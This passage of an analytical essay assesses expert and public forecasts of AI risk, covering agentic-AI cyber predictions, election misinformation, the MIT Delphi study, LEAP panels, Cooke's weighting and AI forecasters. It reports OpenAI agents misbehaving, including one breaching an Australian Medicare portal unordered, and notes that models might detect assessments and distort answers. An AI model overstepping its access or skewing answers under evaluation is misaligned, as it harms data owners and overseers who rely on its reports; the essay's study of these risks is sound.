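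The respondents were right about the direction of change but, by any strict reading, expected it years too early. They did better on questions about routine security problems. The largest group (39%) named keeping software up to date as the biggest security issue in their own organisations, and phishing was the attack that most often worried respondents (36%). Nine years later, unpatched flaws and phishing were the two most common ways attackers got into the organisations in Verizon's data.

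### Misinformation and the elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, until roughly the end of 2025. The ranking was based on severity ratings from 1,490 experts. About three billion people were due to vote in that period, and the Forum warned that false information might undermine the legitimacy of new governments and lead to violent protests.

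News coverage of the ranking concentrated on deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Researchers looked for them during the 2024 elections and found fewer than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. In a later report on the American election, the institute found no evidence that such content had measurably changed the result, but said this was mainly because data on how it affects voters are poor.

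In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by Wired magazine. Half of them were not meant to deceive voters. Some candidates, for instance, used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the deceptive half could usually have been made without AI at modest cost, by hiring an actor or a video editor. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers miss the best fakes, but all three results suggest that AI added little to election deception that year.

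The category on the World Economic Forum's list was false information of every kind, most of which needs no AI, so evidence about AI-generated falsehoods alone doesn't quite refute the respondents' prediction. The prediction looks considerably better when judged against the whole category. In July 2024, false claims that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls in Southport helped to set off riots across England. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents alleged that a coordinated TikTok campaign had promoted the winner. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved, but the annulment is very close to what the Forum had warned about.

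None of this can confirm that misinformation was the most severe risk, because that would require measuring every risk on the list in a common unit. If the unit is deaths, armed conflict between states, which respondents ranked fifth, was clearly more severe than misinformation, since Russia's war in Ukraine killed tens of thousands of people in each of the two years. If the unit is loss of trust in institutions, misinformation might have come first, but no record measures how much of that loss it caused. The 2026 ranking, which put misinformation second, will be no easier to check in 2028.

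### Agentic AI in 2026

Dark Reading's prediction has the nearest deadline, with less than a month of 2026 left. Some sites that repeated the poll's 48% figure for agentic AI described agents as a means of attack, while others, including SecureAuth, described them as targets. An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. The evidence for 2026 is very uneven across these three roles.

Attackers certainly use AI as a tool, and more of them did so late in the year. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would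 have prevented nearly all of them. Darktrace's investigations of ARTEX, the framework that lets agents break into networks, cover a similar period, with intrusions since August.

The rise seems to have been recent. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the agency's head told a conference earlier in the year that it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since October 2025. The two statements measure different things, so we can't calculate the size of the increase from them.

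Anthropic's records of people who misused its Claude models help explain why the attacks looked familiar. The company gave Verizon data on 793 such people from March 2025 to February 2026. The typical one sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and less than 2.5% of the requests involved a technique that was rare in existing malware. Phishing accounted for 44% of the techniques they sought help with for getting into a network, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, although it could still be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom the report doesn't cover.

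Anthropic (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from an extended set of 832 banned accounts, which is that AI is making attackers more dangerous because they now use it in the later and more complex stages of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the full analysis. Both readings could be right, since an attacker who uses only old techniques can still do more harm by using them faster. But Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models.

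One earlier prediction about agents' usefulness to attackers has held up well. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without security fixes. The forecast included a mechanism, a date and a level of confidence, but the NCSC is now also the main source of evidence on whether it came true, which weakens it as a test.

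There are hardly any counts of attacks on AI agents. Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* describes a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, but that is another poll, not a count of incidents. A case from August 2025 shows why these attacks would be difficult to count. Attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy data from many of those companies. Verizon treats this as a breach through a supplier. The attackers got in through an AI product, but they didn't need to trick the AI, and tokens from any other connected program would have worked as well.

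By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, though nobody had ordered an attack. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September. These cases are good evidence that agents cause accidents, but the count depends on what OpenAI looks for and chooses to publish. A company that monitored its agents less closely would publish fewer cases and might well be more dangerous.

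The readers were therefore at least partly right, especially if they were thinking of agents as tools. But evidence about agents as tools can't confirm SecureAuth's version, in which agents are the targets, and neither kind of evidence can show that agents were the top risk.

### Why nobody can score "top attack vector"

Anyone who tried to mark the prediction right or wrong would have to make six decisions that the poll left open:

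1. **Which role counts?** An attack *by* an agent, an attack *on* an agent and an accident are different events.
2. **Which stage of the attack?** Attackers often combine several vectors. In Verizon's data, stolen or guessed passwords were the first step in 13% of breaches and exploited flaws in 31%. At any stage of the attack, passwords come top, with 39%. Even the 13% depends on definitions. It would have been 16% if Verizon hadn't added a category for attackers who trick people with an invented story.
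3. **What does "top" measure?** Phishing led the FBI's list in 2025 with 191,561 complaints, but these cost victims only $216 million. Investment fraud produced 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses.
4. **Which record has the category?** Verizon sorts attackers' actions into seven groups, which Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists as malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. An agent that exploits a software flaw goes under hacking. Agentic AI could be behind every breach in the world and would still not appear at the top of this list.
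5. **Which dates?** Verizon's *2026* report covers November 2024 to October 2025, so it contains nothing from 2026. The year will be split between the next two editions.
6. **How confident were the readers?** The 48% is a share of votes. A reader who was certain and a reader who was guessing count the same.

A version that settles all six might read: "What is the probability that, in a random sample of 500 breaches that began in 2026, the most common first step will be taking over or deceiving an AI agent that the victim operates?" The alternatives would be exploited flaws, phishing and stolen passwords. Presumably very few of the 48% would have given this even a 5% chance, given how far ahead the familiar methods were. It is also much narrower than what most of them probably meant, so it makes sense to ask about each role separately, with a threshold instead of a ranking:

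| Role | Event to forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tool | In at least 10% of the 500 breaches, an agent carried out three or more steps in a row without a person's input |
| Target | In at least 2% of them, attackers first got in through the victim's own agent |
| Accident | At least 50 organisations tell a regulator that an agent exposed personal data with no attacker involved |

The thresholds are illustrative, and a pollster would want to set them where informed people disagree. Two investigators should classify each breach separately, without knowing the forecasts. They need a rule for unclear cases, which would be common for the first question because logs often don't show whether a person or a program issued a command. This is much more work than a reader poll, and most of it would go into building the record.

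### A forecast of cybercrime losses

LEAP's panel has made a forecast about 2026 that uses an existing record. In May and June the Forecasting Research Institute asked what losses the FBI would report for several years under two scenarios, one in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one in which it is rapid. The median expert's answers, in billions of dollars, start from the $20.9 billion reported for 2025:

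| Scenario | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |

Reported losses grew by an average of 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and another year at that rate would bring them to about $26.4 billion. The slow-progress forecast is a little below that trend, and the rapid-progress forecast, which requires growth of 48%, is far above it.

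The FBI will probably publish the actual figure in spring 2027. If it is $27 billion, the first forecast will be off by $2 billion and the second by $4 billion. But the experts made each forecast for a different scenario, and nobody can be sure before 2030 which scenario has come true, and therefore which error counts. Even a total near $31 billion wouldn't prove that AI progress is rapid.

Even an accurate forecast of total losses would not show how much AI contributed, because many other factors affect the total. More than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, so a sharp rise or fall in its price could change the total by billions of dollars. The FBI estimates that one of its operations against investment scams has prevented over $500 million in losses since 2024. Victims may also become more willing to file complaints. Some of the largest losses are never recorded. For example,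 the FBI's total of $32 million for ransomware excludes lost business.

The new AI label doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the two forecasts for 2026 is $6 billion, nearly seven times all the losses that carried the label in 2025. The experts must think either that the label misses most AI-enabled crime or that such crime was about to grow extraordinarily fast. And even a label that was always correct would measure the wrong thing:

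losses caused by AI = actual losses − losses there would have been without AI

Suppose that losses reach $30 billion, and that criminals used AI in cases worth $10 billion. If they would have stolen $8 billion of that anyway, with messages they wrote themselves, AI caused $2 billion of the losses. FBI analysts could estimate the $10 billion by looking for signs of AI in a random sample of complaints, but nobody can observe how much criminals would have stolen without AI.

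## Do structured expert panels do better than ordinary polls?

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts come from a structured panel, whose organisers do more than collect answers. They may show members one another's reasons, test their judgement on questions with known answers, or score their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Structured panels seem to do better than ordinary polls on questions with checkable answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with simple averages of people's separate answers, which is roughly what a poll reports. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of these experiments had students answer general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists estimating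 the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, people answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then decide whether to change their own. The anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor without either knowing who the other is.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT-led study of this kind with 272 experts. In September 2025, the experts were given a list of 24 areas of AI risk and rated only those in which they considered themselves knowledgeable. For each area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" future with no new AI-specific safeguards, and again for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

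In October and November the organisers showed each expert charts of the group's answers, along with other experts' comments, and invited them to revise their own answers. The forms already contained each expert's earlier answers, so experts who didn't want to change anything had little to do. This probably helped keep 214 of the 272 experts taking part until the end, but it may also have discouraged people from reconsidering their answers.

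In the business-as-usual future, the experts' average estimated probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to 12%, but no area fell below 5%.

The organisers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form for self-nominations, and approached others through professional networks. They could track only the first two methods, through which they invited 826 people and received 163 completed surveys, a response rate of 20%. They could not calculate a response rate for the other participants, who numbered at least 51 and perhaps 109.

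Further rounds can't correct for who joined the panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about their own specialty. Someone who studies AI-enabled weapons knows more about them than other people, but probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The bank also has much less to gain from a frightening result than a company that sells protection against the risks being studied.

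### Cooke's classical model

The MIT study weighted every expert's answers equally, regardless of how good their judgement was. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on a test. Risk analysts call it the classical model and have used it on subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanoes.

As a test, the experts first estimate perhaps ten quantities in their field that the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity, they give a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. A well-calibrated expert's range from low to high should contain the true answer about nine times in ten.

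Suppose three experts take such a test:

| Expert | True answers inside the range | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 79% |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Carla | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 21% |

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. To find it, the analyst sorts the true answers into four regions (below the low figure, between low and middle, between middle and high, and above the high figure) and calculates

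2 × number of questions × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

where s is the share of true answers that fell in a region, and p is the share expected there: 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Three of Ben's true answers were below his range, three were above it, and two were in each of the middle regions. That gives

20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln 6 + 2 × 0.2 × ln 0.444) ≈ 15.0

which a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts to a probability of 0.002.

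The information scores in this example are invented. Narrower ranges score higher, which stops Carla from getting the most weight by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the answer. The analyst multiplies each person's accuracy and information scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off such as 0.05, and scales the results to add up to 100%.

The experts also answer the question that the analyst really cares about. Suppose their answers imply that the chance of some kind of attack costing more than $1 billion next year is 20% for Anna, 70% for Ben and 40% for Carla. A poll would report an average of 43%. Cooke's weights give

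0.79 × 20% + 0.21 × 40% ≈ 24%

Ben, who was the most confident and the least accurate, no longer affects the result.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* by calculating the weights from most of the test questions in each study and checking them on the rest. Weighted panels scored better overall than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. They scored better because they were more precise, although their calibration was somewhat worse. Cooke invented the method, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

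The MIT organisers could have added test questions, such as how many complaints the FBI received last year about a certain kind of fraud, and given more weight to participants who answered accurately. It is uncertain how much this would have changed the panel's estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. When that is so, weighting by accuracy barely changes the average.

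### How LEAP works

LEAP checks its panelists' forecasts against what later happens. Its organisers drew up lists of prominent computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, and added superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. About once a month they send out five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. Panelists give probabilities, or low, middle and high estimates, and explain their reasoning. When the outcome is known, the organisers score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. They also award prizes for the best explanations, but keep the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their answers to them.

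Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part in every survey, which is a much bigger commitment than ESPAI, which pays $50 for about 15 minutes. The number who completed the survey still fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but then by only 4%.

A well-designed panel can still have low participation. Of the 4,013 people in Murphy and colleagues' full sampling frame, 280 (about 7%) had completed at least one survey. Participants were more likely than the people first invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe (28% versus 14%), and less likely to work at a top AI laboratory (8% versus 18%). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. As with ESPAI, this is reassuring only about the traits they measured.

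Surveying the same people repeatedly also makes it easier to tell why the median changed. Between two ordinary polls, it may change because respondents changed their minds or because different people replied. LEAP's organisers can check which members changed their answers and read the reasons they gave.

### Two panels and two estimates

The two panels give noticeably different impressions of the next few years. LEAP's ninth survey produced the 62% chance, mentioned earlier, of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen if it did. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, so

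0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

This figure is rough, because multiplying the median answers to two questions may not give a number that any panelist believes. Panelists who think an event is likely may also expect it sooner, which would make the panel's average higher.

It is still odd that 16% is lower than the MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The two studies use the same financial threshold, but the MIT study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher, and its deadline is slightly earlier. If both panels had the same beliefs and understood "harm" the same way, the MIT figure should have been lower.

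"Catastrophe" has no standard meaning in this field. California's law on advanced AI sets a much lower financial threshold than either panel, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out, while LEAP uses a far higher threshold for deaths in a separate question about global catastrophe:

| Definition | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| California's "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None |
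| LEAP's harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 16% by 2031 |
| MIT study's catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% by 2030, for dangerous capabilities |
| LEAP's global catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

Several differences could explain why the MIT figure is higher than LEAP's 16%, and they probably work together.

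**Events and totals.** LEAP asked about an event, while the MIT experts estimated the total harm from each area of risk over five years, which could include many small losses. If AI-enabled fraud cost $25 billion a year, it would pass $100 billion in the fifth year without any single disaster. During testing, the MIT organisers raised their threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. In the news coverage, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) blurred the distinction between events and totals by describing a catastrophic outcome in the study as "an event".

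The MIT scale also counts intangible harms such as "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy as catastrophic, while LEAP's question covers only deaths and damage. An expert who expects no deaths or financial losses could therefore still put 20 points on catastrophe on the MIT scale.

The MIT study reports means and LEAP reports medians. If seven out of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other three put it at 60%, the mean would be 21.5%, the same as the MIT figure, but the median would be 5%. The real answers were surely less extreme, though Saeri and colleagues say their experts differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

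The MIT figure of 21.5% is for a scenario in which nobody adds new safeguards, whereas LEAP's panelists could allow for whatever they thought governments and companies would do. With pragmatic safeguards, the MIT figure is 12%, so LEAP's 16% falls between the two.

The MIT panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who each rated their own areas, while LEAP includes economists and computer scientists who may rarely think about catastrophe. The specialists may be better informed as well as more worried, so this difference in membership doesn't show which panel is right.

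The first four could explain the whole gap even if the two groups agreed about what AI will do. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 21.5% would also agree with one of about 2%, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone setting a budget.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 areas into one total. If each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

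1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the areas overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one very powerful system could increase the risk in most areas at once. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, and their experts never estimated the combined risk.

If AI progress is slow, the median LEAP expert gives a 1% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 2% chance that it does by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, so the experts attribute about two-thirds of the risk to AI.

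Some of the fivefold increase in catastrophe risk that panelists forecast under rapid progress may come from poor regulation, because they may expect rapid progress mainly in a world where governments have failed to regulate AI. That part of the risk would remain if progress slowed, so the forecasts don't show that slowing down would remove most of the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to explain the general problem. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy "if they win" doesn't show that the party's policies would harm it.

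### Twenty points each

The answer sheet may also have raised some of the MIT figures. An expert with 100 points to divide among five levels might start with 20 on each and then adjust. If she adjusts too little, she will leave more points on catastrophe than she thinks it should have.

Psychologists have found this in other subjects. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an even split across the categories the researchers listed. Dividing one category into two therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this partition effect, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

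Nobody seems to have tested for the effect in the MIT study, so for now it is only a hypothesis. A simple version of it is

reported probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

where w is how strongly the even split attracts people. If w were 1, all 24 areas would have scored 20%. Many were well below that, such as false information at 12.8%, so the experts clearly weren't just spreading their points evenly. ESPAI's question about the consequences of machines surpassing people also has five outcomes, and the mean for the worst was only 9%.

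The low scores also limit how large w can be. With pragmatic safeguards, the average for competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to build AI) was 7%. Beliefs can't be negative, so w can't be more than 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35, if it is the same for every area. At that maximum, a reported 10% would correspond to a belief of

(10% − 0.35 × 20%) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 4.6%

This would matter for the headline result, since several of the 18 areas could have passed 10% only because of the format. It might also help explain why every area stayed at 5% or higher even with safeguards, including exposure to toxic content, where a catastrophe means something like civil war or a global breakdown of trust.

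The same formula can't explain the 21.5%, since a pull towards 20% would have lowered that figure slightly. But the even split may attract some experts more strongly than others. Suppose half of them believe 5% but answer 20% because they have no strong view, while the other half believe 23% and say so. The reported mean would be 21.5%, but the mean of what the experts believe would be 14%.

The organisers could easily test whether the format affects the answers by giving half of a new panel the same five levels and the other half eight levels, with "negligible" and "minor" divided into smaller steps. The definition of catastrophe would stay the same, but an even split across the levels would give it 12.5 points instead of 20. If the second group's average for catastrophe were clearly lower, the format would explain at least part of the result. Asking only for the probability of a catastrophe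 wouldn't avoid the problem, because a question with two possible outcomes may draw people towards 50%.

### What structure repairs

Structured panels are good at exposing vague questions. When experts have to explain their numbers, organisers can see that people have understood a question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI in schools for this reason. The MIT experts' comments showed that they couldn't agree on what harm to AI systems themselves would mean on a scale designed for harm to people, so Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts, where ordinary pollsters would probably have published the average.

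A structured panel can also explain disagreement, even when it doesn't reduce it. Comments on one MIT question showed that some experts expected AI systems to pursue goals of their own, while others thought current designs made this impossible. Readers can look for evidence on whether current designs rule this out, which is more useful than knowing that the answers ranged from low to high.

Scoring forecasts is the most important improvement, because it gives people a reason to report what they believe and eventually shows whose judgement was good. There is evidence that scored forecasts can be reliable on ordinary questions. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that events happened roughly as often as forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The study also found consistent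 errors in some high-stakes areas, which are the ones relevant to AI risk.

None of this gives experts feedback on events that almost never happen. Flood risk modelers can check their estimates against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues note, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model.

The MIT estimates will be hard to judge even after 2030. Suppose no catastrophe occurs in any of the 18 areas, and we want to know whether the chance in each was 10% or 2%. If the areas are independent, the probability of seeing no catastrophes is 15% at the 10% risk and 70% at the 2% risk, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 in favour of 2%. If a catastrophe in one area would mean a catastrophe in all of them, the ratio is only 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1. For the intangible harms, people would first have to agree on whether a catastrophe had happened.

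Jackson and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, grew out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed a different way to structure expert estimates. An analyst divides a possible disaster into parts, such as how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through each stage, and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate each part separately, ideally using test results and incident records, instead of giving a single probability for the disaster. This makes it easier to see which assumption most affects the result.

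The steps are hard to combine because they depend on one another. Suppose an attack has four stages and AI gives the attacker a 50% chance of success at each. The whole attack has about a 6% chance of succeeding if the stages are independent, but a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Some dependence is likely, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence is also hard, because even ten quantities have 45 pairs.

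One proposal is to use several imperfect models and check where they agree. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first. That agreement may be enough for a government deciding which safeguards to fund.

The workshop's participants thought that good answers require people who understand both AI and the danger, and that such people are scarce. Some suggested using superforecasters as a partial substitute, though nobody knows how well they would judge technical questions, such as how much a particular AI ability helps with one stage of a cyberattack. Others were interested in replacing some of the experts with AI.

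### AI forecasters

Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. He points to ForecastBench, a continuing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. The best systems are specialised, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so AI systems make skilled forecasts available to many more people.

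AI forecasting improved quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, but it was tested on questions that had already been resolved, so it might have seen the answers. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, which summarises 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that professional forecasters were still ahead in live comparisons. By July, several systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP's median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, so superforecasters underestimated AI progress even in their own field.

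Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores on ForecastBench date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to live contests such as the Metaculus Cup. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) raises another problem. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. None of the 527 forecasters on the August leaderboard, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. A high score on those questions may therefore show mostly that an entrant knew when to use the market price as the forecast.

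Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe also differs greatly from answering a standard forecasting question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but still do worse than top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with history.

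AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Alexander says forecasters have done this every year, and gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

AI forecasters could still be useful for checking a panel's methods. An organiser could put the MIT question to one hundreds of times, with five, six or eight levels, and see whether the probability it gave for catastrophe changed. This would be a cheap way to choose which wordings to test on people, who may respond differently.

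Replacing the panel with AI raises a problem that more accuracy on standard questions won't fix. Jackson and colleagues call it circular to use AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems, especially if future models can tell when people are assessing them and have reason to distort their answers. Even without such distortion, a model's answers draw heavily on what people have written, including surveys of AI risk. If a model trained on the MIT study estimates the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 20%, it may only be repeating the panel's answer.

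## How far should a survey move an estimate of risk?

Even with better panels, it would still be unsettled whether anyone should act on the numbers. Some critics think a probability of AI catastrophe is no basis for policy, whoever gives it, while survey organisers reply that governments already act on guesses. The critics are mostly right about probabilities of extinction, but their arguments don't apply to several other uses of a survey.

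### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the view that governments must be able to explain the probability behind a decision to stop people from doing something, such as releasing an AI model for anyone to download. They see only three possible sources for that probability.

An estimate of risk could come from past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

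An estimate of risk could come from theory, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with their size, so they can extrapolate to an impact large enough to end civilisation. Nobody has a comparable law for risks that depend on technology and governments.

That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

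Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify trusting a forecaster who doesn't explain their estimates. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two would have to answer about a trillion questions before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

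That number depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in who gets the easier set affects the result far more than anything else does. If both answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 on events with a true probability below 1%. Even 800 is far out of reach, because the questions would have to resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill to carry over, and the XPT had only 38 questions with known outcomes across all subjects.

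Psychology offers a broader test of when to trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who judge well. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions they agreed on. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Long-range political forecasters meet neither, and in Philip Tetlock's research they did no better than people who simply read newspapers.

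The test applies to individual tasks rather than whole professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. A security analyst who decides whether an alert is a real intrusion will often learn the answer within days, but she gets no such feedback on her opinion about the worst threat of 2030. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher soon finds out whether a training method works but can't get better at forecasting extinction through practice. Asking respondents how sure they are doesn't help, because people can't tell which of their own intuitions come from skill.

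Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick intuition, so their argument applies directly to a survey that takes 15 minutes, but less to someone who has spent a year modelling a risk.

Both arguments apply most strongly to estimates of the absolute probability of catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein's also gives reason to doubt long-range rankings of risks, but it supports asking people about events they have recently dealt with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because those come true or fail often enough to show who forecasts them well. Neither argument counts against using a survey to find out what practitioners believe.

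### The case for asking anyway

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that ESPAI refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried. If that claim were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. The refutation holds even if every respondent is wrong about AI, because it requires only that many of them are worried. She also argues that their worry justifies looking into the danger.

Her other reply is that policy can't avoid guesses. A government that rushes a technology is betting that the harm will be small, whether or not anyone writes down a number. A little arithmetic makes the hidden number visible:

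break-even probability = cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. It breaks even if the chance of disaster without it is 1 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 2%.

Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. That is plausible when the question is what AI will be able to do next year. For extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the researchers' hunches rest on no special evidence and are worth no more than the decision-maker's. Grace says the forecasts are often a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

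The break-even formula also shows when disagreement about the risk doesn't affect the decision. If experts' estimates of the disaster ran from 0.25% to 12%, they would fall on both sides of the 2% break-even point, and no survey could settle whether the safeguard was worthwhile. But if the same safeguard cost $100 million, it would break even at 0.2%, and all of those experts should favour it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

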